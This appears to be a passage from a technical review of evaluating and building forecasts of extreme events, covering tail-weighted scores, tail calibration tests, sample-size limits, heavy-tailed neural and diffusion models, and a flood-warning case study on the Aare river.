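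Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose coefficients and variance drift over time had a better average CRPS than a simpler one with constant variance. But the simpler model scored better on the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models in the study also appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of their skill.

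The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as with earthquakes and recessions. It doesn't arise when an evaluator selects cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by examining every day with a predicted flood probability above 10%. Setting a threshold in advance is also safe if all cases stay in the evaluation. For example, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) took its heat thresholds from the climate of 1979 to 2017 before scoring forecasts for 2022.

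### A score that concentrates on the tail

The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasises extremes without dropping any cases. It puts the weight inside the integral, on the levels z at which the score compares forecast and outcome:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The usual choice sets w(z) to 1 above a threshold r and to 0 below it. An outcome y below r still adds ∫ (1 − F(z))² dz, taken over all z above r, to the score. This term penalizes false alarms and restores the correct ranking in the table.

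The weighted score can compare forecasts at levels where outcomes are available. The integrand at each level z is the squared error of the predicted probability that the outcome is at or below z, so a better average score reflects better probabilities across the levels above r. Two forecasts that differ only below r get the same score.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, defend such comparisons against the impossibility result for scores. They point out that mixing a tiny amount of another distribution into the true distribution can change the variance as drastically as it changes ξ, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. They argue that scores remain useful for forecasts of annual maxima or of excesses over a threshold, as long as ξ is not the only thing of interest.

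They also identify a problem with averaging over many locations. The CRPS measures errors in the units of the outcome, so if rainfall varies ten times as widely at one site as at another, the same proportional error in the predicted spread adds ten times as much to the score there. The average may then mostly reflect the wettest sites. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues propose a scaled version of the weighted score. It divides each score by the average score the forecast would get if it were correct, and adds a logarithmic term so that forecasters can't gain by overstating the spread.

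The weighted score is misleading when r is above every outcome in the sample. Each case then contributes only the false-alarm penalty, so the forecast with the lightest tail scores best. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with samples of 100 outcomes whose upper tail followed a Student-t distribution with ν = 4. They compared a standard Gaussian forecast with an equal mixture of the Gaussian and the true distribution. The mixture has the better expected score under any proper rule, but as they raised r, significant results in its favour disappeared and mistaken ones in favour of the Gaussian became more common. At r = 6, about 82% of such samples contain no outcome above the threshold, and the Gaussian scores better in all of them.

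Weighting may add little even at lower thresholds. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that if one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test between them compares their total unweighted log scores over all the data. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores did not consistently detect differences better than unweighted ones, even in a setting designed to favour weighting.

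### How often and how far

A score ranks forecasts against each other, but the winner's probabilities may still be badly wrong. Tail calibration, which Allen and colleagues introduced, tests the probabilities themselves. It splits the probability of an extreme outcome into two factors:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) · P(Y > t + x | Y > t)

The first factor is how often outcomes exceed the threshold t, and the second is how far above it they go. To test both on n past forecasts F₁, …, Fₙ with outcomes y₁, …, yₙ:

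1. Add up the predicted probabilities of exceeding t, which gives the expected number of exceedances. The occurrence ratio is the observed number divided by this sum. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understated the risk.
2. For each outcome above t, compute the excess PIT, (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)). If the predicted sizes are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. For each u between 0 and 1, count the exceedances with an excess PIT of at most u and divide by the expected number of exceedances from step 1. This combined ratio should equal u.

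Suppose a forecast put 2% of its probability above the threshold and 0.5% above the level the river reached. The excess PIT is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, which means that three-quarters of the forecast's probability above the threshold was for smaller floods than the one that occurred. If too many excess PIT values are close to 1, the predicted tail is too light.

A forecaster can predict the sizes of excesses over a threshold t correctly while misstating how often they occur. If the forecaster understates the probability of exceeding t and every higher level by a factor of 1,000, the factor cancels from the excess PIT, so its histogram is still flat.

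A forecast can also correctly predict how often outcomes exceed a threshold but not by how much. In an example from Allen and colleagues, each outcome is exponential with its own rate, and the forecaster issues an exponential distribution with an unrelated rate drawn from the same population. Averaged over cases, the predicted probability of exceeding any threshold is correct, so the expected occurrence ratio is 1 at every threshold. But very large outcomes come mostly from cases with unusually low rates, and the forecaster doesn't know which cases those are. With the gamma-distributed rates of the next example, only about 14% of outcomes above the 99.9% level have an excess PIT below 0.5, instead of the half expected under a calibrated forecast.

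The combined ratio shows both checks on one graph, but errors in frequency and size can partly cancel. Suppose exceedances occur twice as often as forecast, and only a quarter of them have an excess PIT below 0.5. The combined ratio at u = 0.5 is then 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as for a calibrated forecast, although the curve reaches 2 at u = 1. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* proposes multiplying the occurrence ratio by the u-quantile of the excess PITs instead, so that understating either the frequency or the sizes raises the curve.

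Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome, but data can only test it at particular thresholds. The highest useful threshold is well below the largest observation.

### Passing overall and failing in the tail

A forecaster can pass the ordinary PIT check and fail badly in the tail. Suppose outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1, and a forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The PIT values are spread evenly over the upper half of their range with the first forecast and over the lower half with the second, so the combined histogram is flat. But the two forecasts give an outcome above 0.99 probabilities of 0.5% and 50.5%, which average 25.5%, while the true probability is 1%.

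A forecaster can also pass the tail tests on average but fail for particular inputs. Allen and colleagues illustrate this with outcomes that are exponential with rate Δ, where Δ stands for information such as the state of the weather. Across cases Δ follows a gamma distribution, which makes the pooled outcomes follow a GPD with ξ = 1/4 and σ = 1. Three forecasters again compete:

- The ideal forecaster knows Δ and issues the correct exponential distribution.
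- The climatological forecaster ignores Δ and issues the pooled GPD every time.
- The extremist knows Δ but issues an exponential distribution whose mean is 40% too large.

The extremist forecaster fails the tail tests. Its occurrence ratio is about 0.42 at the 99% level of the pooled outcomes and falls towards 0.26 as the threshold rises. The ideal and climatological forecasters both pass. But the right shape parameter for any given input is ξ = 0, which the extremist has and the climatological forecaster does not. A model can therefore pass on average without having the right ξ for each input.

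The climatological forecast is the best available to someone who can't observe Δ, but it is nearly useless as a warning to someone who can, because it always gives a 1% chance of exceeding the 99% level. The true chance is about 12% when Δ = 0.25 and about 1 in 5,700 when Δ = 1.

To catch this, an evaluator can group the cases by an input and repeat the tests in each group. With a million simulated cases and three groups, Allen and colleagues found that the ideal forecaster passed in every group and the climatological forecaster did not. Grouping by the forecast itself can reveal other errors. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each time and states either half or one and a half times the true probability of exceeding every extreme level. The stated probabilities are right on average and in their relative sizes, but the occurrence ratio is 2 for the forecasts that are too low and 2/3 for those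 that are too high.

Each split leaves fewer exceedances per group. With 60 exceedances and three equal groups, each test has about 20. A model may also have dozens of inputs to group by, and it could pass for groups based on season but fail for groups based on soil moisture.

### How many exceedances are enough?

Suppose 10,000 independent forecasts predict a total of 20 exceedances and 35 occur, giving an occurrence ratio of 35/20 = 1.75. Because exceedances are rare, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and an observed count of 35 gives a 95% interval of about 24 to 49 for its expected value. Dividing by 20 gives an interval of 1.2 to 2.4 for the ratio. If the forecasts were right, 35 or more exceedances would occur only about 0.15% of the time, so the forecasts almost certainly understated the risk, though it isn't clear by how much.

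Suppose the evaluator raises the threshold until the forecasts predict only 3 exceedances, and 6 occur. The ratio is 2, which looks worse, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 4.4. Correct forecasts would produce 6 or more exceedances about 8% of the time, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the forecasts are wrong.

If the true risk is twice the predicted risk, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy once the predicted number of exceedances reaches about 12. That takes 12,000 independent forecasts if the predicted probability of each exceedance is 1 in 1,000, and 12 million if it is 1 in a million.

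Checking the sizes of exceedances takes more of them than checking their frequency. In the earlier example, the forecast replaces a GPD tail with ξ = 1/3 by an exponential tail with the same mean excess. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common test of whether excess PITs are uniform, compares their cumulative distribution with the diagonal. The largest gap in this example is only about 0.09. The test will usually miss it with 100 exceedances, and the chance of detecting it becomes better than even at about 200. If one outcome in 200 exceeds the threshold, collecting that many exceedances takes about 40,000 forecasts.

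These calculations all assume independent cases, but extremes often occur together. Suppose the 10,000 forecasts cover groups of five neighbouring weather stations, and every storm that pushes one station above the threshold pushes all five above it. The 35 exceedances then come from only 7 storms, compared with the 4 storms that the forecasts predicted.

| Situation | Predicted | Observed | Ratio | 95% interval |
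|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent exceedances | 20 | 35 | 1.75 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| The same exceedances in groups of five | 4 storms | 7 storms | 1.75 | 0.7 to 3.6 |
| Independent exceedances, higher threshold | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 4.4 |

Dependence leaves the ratio unchanged but widens the interval so much that the strong evidence against the forecasts disappears. If storms vary in size, the interval is even wider, because a few large storms can account for most of the exceedances.

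The simplest way to allow for dependence is to count storms instead of stations. Wessel and colleagues use a moving-block bootstrap, which resamples blocks of consecutive cases so that neighbouring cases stay together. When comparing the scores of two forecasts made k steps ahead, Lerch and colleagues add to the usual variance twice the covariances between score differences up to k − 1 steps apart, because forecasts with overlapping horizons are affected by some of the same unexpected events. No adjustment can make up for a record that contains only a few independent storms.

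### A test on European rainfall

Allen and colleagues applied their diagnostics to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, a total of 81,548 forecasts. The starting point was an ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which consists of 51 simulations. They compared four ways of turning the ensemble into a predictive distribution:

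- The raw ensemble gives each simulation equal probability. If all 51 are below a threshold, the predicted chance of exceeding it is zero.
- The smoothed ensemble is a logistic distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation.
- The corrected logistic forecast adjusts the location and scale using 20 years of past forecasts.
- The corrected GEV forecast makes the same kind of adjustment but uses a generalized extreme value distribution, whose shape parameter ξ allows a power-law tail.

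All three continuous distributions treat negative values as zero rainfall. A logistic tail falls exponentially, so ξ = 0. Allen and colleagues fitted both corrected forecasts by minimising the CRPS. They tested thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of rainfall.

Both corrections made the forecasts considerably more reliable overall, but the logistic version's tail was too light. At 10 and 15 mm, the logistic forecast and both versions of the uncorrected ensemble failed the tests of frequency and size, with p-values (the probability of a discrepancy at least this large if the forecasts are right) indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator using only the standard checks would have accepted the logistic version, whose average CRPS was about 1% better than that of the GEV version.

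Allen and colleagues conclude that the GEV forecast was calibrated in the tail. Their p-values for it are less tidy:

| Threshold | p-value for frequency | p-value for size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At each threshold, the GEV forecast fails one of the two tests at the 5% level. Some of these failures may be minor, because with about 2,400 observations above 5 mm, a test can detect errors too small to matter. The tests also treat all 81,548 cases as independent, although they come from only about 730 days and nearby stations often share the same rain, so the true p-values are probably larger. The study gives good evidence that the GEV tail was much better than the logistic one, and weaker evidence that it was right. It gives little evidence about rainfall far above 15 mm, an amount that is heavy but not catastrophic.

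### When heavy tails break the test itself

Many regression models report only a prediction and a standard deviation, so evaluators can't compute excess PITs and usually check calibration in one of two other ways. Here, eᵢ is the error in case i and uᵢ is the predicted standard deviation.

- The relative calibration error (RCE) compares the root mean squared error with the square root of the average predicted variance: RCE = 1 − √(mean of eᵢ²) / √(mean of uᵢ²). It should be 0.
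- The mean squared z-score (ZMS) divides each error by its own predicted standard deviation first: ZMS = mean of (eᵢ/uᵢ)². It should be 1.

Both follow from the same assumption, that each error is uᵢ times a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so they should agree. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, found that they often don't. The two statistics led to conflicting conclusions on five of nine datasets from chemistry and materials science, each with between 2,040 and 13,885 predictions. Six of the nine concern diffusion or perovskites (a class of crystals), one concerns molecular energies, and two concern how compounds divide between oil and water. The statistics agreed on only 14 of another 33 datasets of materials properties.

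To find out which statistic was unreliable, Pernot simulated datasets of 5,000 correctly calibrated predictions. A 95% confidence interval should contain the target value in about 95% of the datasets. When only the predicted variances had a heavy tail, the ZMS intervals did so in every case tested, but the RCE intervals contained the target in fewer than 80% of datasets in the most extreme case. A few very large predicted variances can dominate the average variance in the RCE. In the ZMS, a large uᵢ makes its own term small, so it has little effect on the result.

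A test on the nine real datasets supported this explanation. Removing up to 10% of cases, those with the largest predicted uncertainties, moved the RCE outside its original confidence interval in three datasets, while the ZMS always stayed inside its own.

The ZMS also fails when the z-scores themselves have heavy tails. If they follow a Student-t with ν of 4 or less, their squares have infinite variance. In Pernot's simulations, the intervals for both statistics became unreliable below about ν = 6, and at ν = 2.1 they contained the target only about 65% of the time. The intervals came from bootstrapping, which resamples the observed cases, so a sample that happens to contain no huge errors produces an interval that is too narrow.

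A confidence interval can also be too wide to be useful. In one of the 33 datasets, on the elasticity of materials, five outlying errors raised the ZMS to about 820 instead of 1. The dataset still passed the test because the same outliers made the interval very wide.

Pernot recommends using the ZMS rather than the RCE, and checking the squared errors, z-scores and uncertainties for skewness to flag datasets where neither statistic is reliable. The simulations support this better than the 33 extra datasets do, because the method that produced those datasets' uncertainties had already moved the ZMS towards 1. Recalibration methods that use these statistics to rescale a model's uncertainties probably have the same weakness.

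Even a reliable ZMS tests only the variance, so a Gaussian forecast can pass when the errors follow a much heavier-tailed Student-t.

Pernot considers prediction intervals or full distributions the most promising alternative to standard deviations. They allow tests that no single error can dominate, because however large the error is, an outcome adds either 0 or 1 to a count of exceedances, and its excess PIT lies between 0 and 1.

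## Experiments that change only the output distribution or the loss

When a forecast's tail fails a test, the cause could be the output family, the training loss, the network or the data. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the task and network fixed and changing one other factor at a time. Heavier-tailed versions have usually performed better in such comparisons, but the most extreme explicit threshold in these studies is the 99.9% level, and some studies did not measure the tail at all.

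### Where a flow should get its heavy tail

Extreme inputs can ruin a network's training. In Hickling and Prangle's regression test, this problem got worse as the number of inputs grew. With ν = 1 and ReLU activations, the median test error was 3.45 with 5 inputs and 336 with 100. Even with 5 inputs, the worst of the five runs had an error of 1,930.

They then trained flows on a target with known tails. All but one of its variables are independent Student-t draws, and the last equals one of the others plus Gaussian noise, so there is only one relationship to learn. Each run used 2,000 observations for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The flows shared their main layers but differed in their input noise or final transform. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per variable when the target has ten variables, and lower is better. "Failed" means that at least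 one of ten runs did not converge.

| Flow | ν = 0.5 | ν = 1 | ν = 2 | ν = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | failed | failed | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Student-t noise, learned ν | 7.13 | 2.63 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| Student-t noise, true ν | 4.48 | 2.63 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| Final tail transform, learned ξ | 3.55 | 2.47 | 1.93 | 1.47 |
| Final tail transform, true ξ | 3.54 | 2.46 | 1.93 | 1.47 |
| COMET, true ξ | 3.63 | 2.46 | 1.93 | 1.47 |

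The final transform is clearly better when ν is 1 or less, where the target has no finite mean. At ν = 2 it beats Student-t noise by only 0.02 per variable, and at ν = 30 the choice hardly matters.

The methods differed more when Hickling and Prangle fitted flows to the target's formula instead of to samples. They measured how efficiently draws from each flow could stand in for draws from the target, where 1 is perfect. With 50 variables and ν = 1, the final transform reached 0.75 and Student-t noise only 0.02, although both methods had the true tail weight. Knowing the tail weight is therefore not enough if extreme inputs prevent the rest of the flow from training well.

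COMET's good scores are more surprising, because its tails are lognormal, with ξ = 0. Hickling and Prangle suggest but do not test that lognormal and GPD tails look alike at the levels a sample reaches. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a COMET flow with the correct GPD is exact up to the level that one outcome in 2,000 exceeds, and its internal map is linear beyond that. The error in both tails then worsens the expected log score by about 0.000005 per variable, whatever the true ξ. The table rounds scores to 0.01, so even a penalty hundreds of times larger would not show up in it.

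For an event 10,000 times rarer than that level, the same flow's estimate is too low by a factor of 24. COMET's result in the table is therefore evidence that it fits well where the data lie, but the score is almost unaffected by how well it fits beyond them.

### Student-t noise in a weather model

Weather data provide a harder test, because nobody knows the true distribution. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) trained diffusion models to predict conditions one hour ahead from the current state, using an archive from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, a US forecasting model with a grid spacing of a few kilometres. The two targets were vertically integrated liquid (the total liquid water in a column of air), which has a heavy upper tail, and vertical wind, which has a heavy lower tail.

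Their small change to the standard model is to draw the noise from a Student-t distribution instead of a Gaussian. The training loss is still the squared error of the denoised field. The tail distance in the table is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic computed in the tails, which is the largest gap there between the generated and real cumulative distributions. Lower values are better in every column.

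| Target | Noise | CRPS | Root-mean-square error | Tail distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | Gaussian | 1.696 | 4.473 | 0.715 |
| Liquid water | Student-t, ν = 5 | 1.609 | 4.361 | 0.665 |
| Liquid water | Student-t, ν = 3 | 1.649 | 4.526 | 0.419 |
| Vertical wind | Gaussian | 0.304 | 0.664 | 0.345 |
| Vertical wind | Student-t, ν = 5 | 0.301 | 0.674 | 0.323 |
| Vertical wind | Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.295 | 0.734 | 0.111 |

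Setting ν = 3 gave the best tail results for both targets. For vertical wind, it cut the tail distance by two-thirds but raised the root-mean-square error by 11%. For liquid water, a designer who chose ν by CRPS would pick 5 and lose most of the tail improvement.

The Student-t forecasts of liquid water were still far too narrow. Pandey and colleagues found that the ratio of forecast spread to actual error, which should be 1, was 0.20 with Gaussian noise and only 0.31 with the best Student-t version.

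Pandey and colleagues compared Student-t models with two modified Gaussian models on a related task, generating weather fields without any inputs. One Gaussian model compressed the extreme values before training, and the other adjusted the noise levels to each variable's range. The best Student-t version had a smaller tail distance than either.

### Three kinds of noise in one network

A designer who uses Student-t noise has to choose ν. *Adapting Noise to Data* (Chemseddine, Kornhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the noise from the data. It gives each pixel of each weather variable its own one-dimensional noise distribution, and adjusts these distributions to reduce how far noise must move to become data. A flow-matching network then learns the remaining structure, such as how rain at neighbouring pixels is related.

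The precipitation experiment kept the same 35-million-parameter network and changed only the noise. The data were 100,000 weather fields of 64 by 64 pixels from a smaller version of the same US archive. Each model generated 20,000 fields, and their pixels were pooled. The threshold was the 99.9th percentile of real precipitation.

| Error above the 99.9% level | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 4 | Learned noise |
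|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error in how often pixels exceed it | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Relative error in the mean of those pixels | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Tail distance | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Learned noise was best on all three measures. Its predicted average size for extreme rain was nearly right, but its predicted frequency was still badly wrong.

How badly the models misestimated extreme rain depends on whether they produced too little or too much, which the published figures do not show. If they produced too little, the Gaussian version, with an error of 0.97, produced 3% of the correct amount, and the version with learned noise, with an error of 0.76, produced about a quarter. If they produced too much, both were wrong by a factor of less than two.

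Another of their measures, kurtosis (the fourth moment about the mean divided by the squared variance), was nearly six times as high in the Gaussian model's rain as in real rain. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Gaussian noise just made the distribution of rain too close to a Gaussian. The higher kurtosis could mean too many extremes. It could also mean too few wet pixels, because the kurtosis of a variable that is almost always zero rises as its non-zero values become rarer.

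The noise that performed best does not have a power-law tail either. Chemseddine and colleagues describe it with a flexible curve that becomes a straight line far from the centre, and on the scale they use, a straight line produces an exponential tail. Its ξ is therefore 0, while the Student-t it outperformed has ξ = 1/4. The learned noise did better because it matched the scale and shape of each variable within the range of the data. The Student-t used the same ν and scale for every pixel and variable, including temperature, so a better-tuned version might have closed part of the gap.

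The model also took no inputs, so it could score perfectly on these measures and still give no warning of a storm, as a climatological forecast can.

### Student-t outputs in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. In *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) drew weights repeatedly and used the mean and standard deviation of the resulting predictions to set the likelihood, the distribution that scores each observed outcome in training. They compared Gaussian, skewed Gaussian and Student-t (ν = 5) likelihoods, and repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds.

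The researchers expected the best likelihood to be the one that matched the noise in the data, but it often wasn't. The simplest task was to learn y = x³ plus Gaussian, skewed or Student-t noise. With 3,000 observations, the Student-t likelihood had a significantly better CRPS in 10 of 12 combinations of noise and network, and the other two showed no clear difference. With 300 observations, the Student-t likelihood never won, and the Gaussian won five times, including once on data with Student-t noise.

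A larger simulated task had 20 inputs, five outputs and either 10,000 or 50,000 observations. Hsia and colleagues report that the Student-t had a significantly better CRPS in 63 of 80 combinations. But with 10,000 observations and a small amount of Student-t noise, the Gaussian did better in three of the four networks.

On real data, the Student-t had a lower average CRPS than the Gaussian in 15 of 18 networks. Nine networks predicted the output of a power plant, using 9,568 observations, and nine forecast German electricity demand. For the power plant, the improvement was less than 2% in six of the nine networks. In one deeper network, the CRPS was 7.19 with the Gaussian and 2.21 with the Student-t, apparently because most of the Gaussian runs never learned the task. Much of the benefit may therefore come from more stable training, since a single large error has less influence on a Student-t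 fit.

None of these scores measures the tail, and a preliminary test with Gaussian noise shows that they barely constrain it. The average CRPS was 0.14 for ν = 5, 7, 10 and 15, even though, with equal variances, an outcome above six standard deviations is about 50 times as likely under ν = 5 as under ν = 15.

In the same test, the CRPS rose to 4.54 at ν = 2, probably because of how Hsia and colleagues set the scale rather than because very heavy tails fail. A Student-t with ν = 2 has infinite variance, so no scale can match the variance of the predictions, and their formula sets the scale to 0.00001 in this case. They did not test ν = 3 or 4.

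### Skewed mixtures for bubbles and crashes

A single Student-t has only one peak, so it poorly describes a price bubble that may either keep growing or burst. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas, 2026) instead uses a mixture of skewed Student-t distributions. A neural network outputs the weight, location, scale, skewness and ν of each component.

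They tested it on simulated series with explosive episodes. In the simplest, the current value is 0.9 times the next value plus a random shock:

X_t = 0.9 X_{t+1} + ε_t

Forward in time, a large value tends to grow by about 11% per step until it suddenly collapses. The shocks follow α-stable distributions, which include the Gaussian (α = 2) and the Cauchy (α = 1) and have power-law tails when α is below 2. When α = 1.4, an extreme value has an 86% chance of growing for one more step and a 48% chance of growing for five more.

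These series also show why a pooled tail can mislead a designer. Across the whole series, the shape parameter is ξ = 1/α, which is 1 for Cauchy shocks. But the next value has to be plausible both as a value of the series and as a continuation of the current one, so its density given the current value is proportional to the product of two power-law densities. This gives ξ = 1/(2α + 1), which is 1/3 for Cauchy shocks. The network restricts ν to between 2 and 100, so it can express this conditional tail but not the pooled one.

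In each experiment, Dumitrescu and colleagues estimated the process from 300 observations, trained the network on 2,000 values simulated from the estimate, and tested forecasts on 1,000 values from the true process. They compared the network with two methods designed for such series and two general density estimators, and recalibrated all five methods in the same way.

For one-step forecasts, the mixture scored best in 294 of 300 comparisons across four processes, five values of α and 15 scores. For the process above with α = 1.4, its CRPS was 1.36, against 2.95 for the best competitor, and its threshold-weighted CRPS above the 95% level was 0.54, against 1.24. These are reductions of 54% overall and 56% in the tail, so the mixture seems to forecast better everywhere rather than specifically in the tail.

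The true predictive distribution is known when the shocks are Cauchy, so Dumitrescu and colleagues could compare each forecast with it directly. When the current value was extreme, the mixture's KL divergence from the truth was 0.38, against 2.97 for the next-best method. When the current value was ordinary, one of the specialised methods did slightly better, at 0.13 against the mixture's 0.17. This comparison tests forecasts made from extreme starting points, not estimates of the probability of extreme outcomes.

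These results cannot be used to tell how much the Student-t components contribute, because the competitors are entirely different estimators. Comparing the model with a mixture of Gaussians that uses the same network and training would isolate that contribution.

### Changing the loss

A designer can also keep the output family and change the training loss. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tests two ways of doing this on UK wind speeds, using models that range from simple parametric ones to generative networks. The first is to train on a weighted score that emphasises high wind speeds, and the second is to add a penalty for tail miscalibration to the usual loss. Both can improve the calibration of forecasts for extreme winds, but they worsen it for ordinary winds.

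An example shows why this trade-off arises when the output family is wrong. Suppose outcomes follow a Student-t with ν = 3 and variance one, and the forecast must be a Gaussian centred on zero. To give outcomes above 5 their correct probability of 1 in 620, the Gaussian needs a standard deviation of 1.7. But it then puts 56% of outcomes more than one unit from the centre, compared with a true share of 18%, and it still understates the probability of exceeding 10 by a factor of about 100,000. A loss that corrects the tail at 5 therefore makes the centre less accurate, and it leaves ξ unchanged.

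A more flexible family could in principle be accurate in both places, but no weighting can add information about levels that the training data do not reach.

Dumitrescu and colleagues weight the training examples instead. If 5% of the starting values count as extreme, each of those examples has 20 times the influence of an ordinary one. Selecting on the starting value avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because the weight does not depend on the outcome. They warn that the weights make a model overestimate extremes, and they add a recalibration step to correct this. A flexible enough network should need little correction, because a weight that depends only on the inputs does not change the best forecast for each input. The weighting matters when the network's capacity or data are limited, because it then improves the fit for extreme starting values and worsens it for the others.

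### Fixed families and flexible ones

The studies used different data and scores, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The table shows how far into the tail each study's evaluation went.

| Study | Best version | Deepest tail measure | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickling and Prangle | final tail transform | none, only the average log score | unknown in the tail |
| Pandey and colleagues | Student-t noise, ν = 3 | tail distance | 0.42 for liquid water, 0.11 for wind |
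| Chemseddine and colleagues | learned noise | 99.9% level, pooled pixels | 76% in frequency, 6% in mean size |
| Hsia and colleagues | Student-t likelihood, ν = 5 | none, only CRPS and squared error | unknown in the tail |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues | mixture of skewed Student-t distributions | 95% level | less than half the best competitor's weighted score at α = 1.4 |

A fixed heavy-tailed family works best when it resembles the true distribution or when extreme errors would otherwise disrupt training. A more flexible distribution works best when there is enough data to fit it, as in the precipitation dataset, which contains about 400 million pixel values, about 400,000 of them above the 99.9th percentile. Neighbouring pixels share the same storms, so the effective number of independent extremes is much smaller, but it is still enough to learn a shape that no single Student-t would match.

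The abundance of data also limits what the result shows. Only about one in a thousand observations exceeds the 99.9% level, but this dataset is large enough that the level lies well inside the observed range. The same is true of the 95% level in a simulated series of 2,000 values, about 100 of which exceed it. These experiments therefore test how well a model reproduces the part of the tail that the data cover. A flexible curve can do best on this test and still be less accurate than a rough power law at levels beyond the data.

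### What a chosen target leaves out

Simulated targets let the researcher compare a model's estimates with the right answer. But a researcher who draws data from a Student-t also assumes that ordinary observations carry information about ξ, and that the power law continues forever and never changes. These assumptions may not hold for real floods and crashes.

Dumitrescu and colleagues include some realistic uncertainty in their simulations by estimating the process from only 300 observations instead of giving the network the true parameters. But they always fit a process from the class that generated the data. An analyst with a real price series does not know whether the series came from that class, and a network trained on simulations from a wrong model will reproduce that model's tail.

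Hickling and Prangle's results show that a conclusion from simulated data may not hold on real data. On their simulated data, a final transform that learned ξ during training did as well as one given the true value. On daily returns for up to 300 heavily traded US stocks, estimating ξ for each stock first and holding it fixed gave clearly better scores than learning it with the rest of the flow, and they do not know why. They trained on 1,292 days, validated on 645 and tested on the 1,290 days after mid-September 2017. Each stock therefore has only about 13 training returns above its 99% level, and the average log score does not show whether either version modelled the tail correctly beyond those returns.

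## Extremes held out in rivers, markets and regression benchmarks

In a simulation the researcher knows the true quantile for every input, but a river or a stock market provides only one outcome a day. Evaluators of real forecasts therefore count how often outcomes exceed the predicted quantiles, and the length of the record limits how far into the tail they can count. The most extreme test described here uses a river flow expected about once a century. Two of the three benchmarks of general-purpose models stop at the 90th percentile.

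### A network that sets the GPD for each day

Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, let a neural network choose the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) for each input. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a quantile model to predict a moderately high quantile for each input, such as the 80% level.
2. For each training outcome above its predicted quantile, record the excess z. The prediction should come from a model that did not train on that outcome, because overfitting would distort the excesses.
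3. Train a second network to output a scale σ(x) and a shape ξ(x) that minimise the sum of log σ(x) + (1 + 1/ξ(x)) · log(1 + ξ(x)z/σ(x)) over the excesses. This is the negative log-likelihood of the GPD.
4. Use the GPD to extrapolate from the 80% quantile to the extreme one.

The second network worked better with the predicted 80% quantile as an extra input and with ν = σ(1 + ξ) as an output instead of σ. Estimation errors in σ and ξ tend to offset each other, which destabilises training, whereas errors in ν and ξ are nearly uncorrelated in large samples.

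An 80% threshold is low for extreme value work, because many of the excesses are fairly ordinary outcomes. Pasche and Engelke found that it gave the most accurate quantiles in their time series simulation, although nearby thresholds did almost as well. They reason that a network has to learn how the tail varies with the inputs, so it needs more excesses than fitting a single GPD does. The network's flexibility can also offset some of the bias from a low threshold.

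That simulation had 7,000 training observations, and the true ξ was zero for every input. The network's error in the extreme quantiles was smaller than that of every competing method, including boosted trees with GPD tails, and the gap widened towards the highest levels. At the 99.95% level, which only three or four of the training outcomes would exceed, its predictions still followed the true quantiles closely. In three further simulations with Student-t noise, the true ξ ranged from about 0.1 to 1/3 depending on the input. The network again had the smallest error, up to the 99.99% level. But every GPD method used the true 80% quantiles in those three simulations, so they tested only the second half of the procedure.

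### Four floods on the Aare

Pasche and Engelke trained the method on daily flows of the Aare river in Bern from 1930 to 1958 and tested it on the years to 2014 without refitting. The model forecasts the next day from the previous ten days of flow at Bern and at a station upstream, and of rainfall at six weather stations. They had about 1,550 excesses for fitting the GPD network.

The test centres on the 100-year level, estimated by a conventional analysis of annual maximum flows in the training years. On an average day, the chance of exceeding this level is about 1 in 36,500. On 21 August 2005, the day before the station's largest recorded flood, the model gave a chance of about 2.5% for the next day, 920 times the average.

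Pasche and Engelke suggest issuing a warning when the predicted chance of exceeding the 100-year level is at least about 0.3%, which is 100 times the average. The river exceeded that level in four separate episodes during the test period, and this rule would have given a warning before each one. It would have issued about 74 warnings in total, or 1.3 a year, so about one in 18 was followed by an exceedance. That could be acceptable for an inexpensive precaution such as putting crews on standby.

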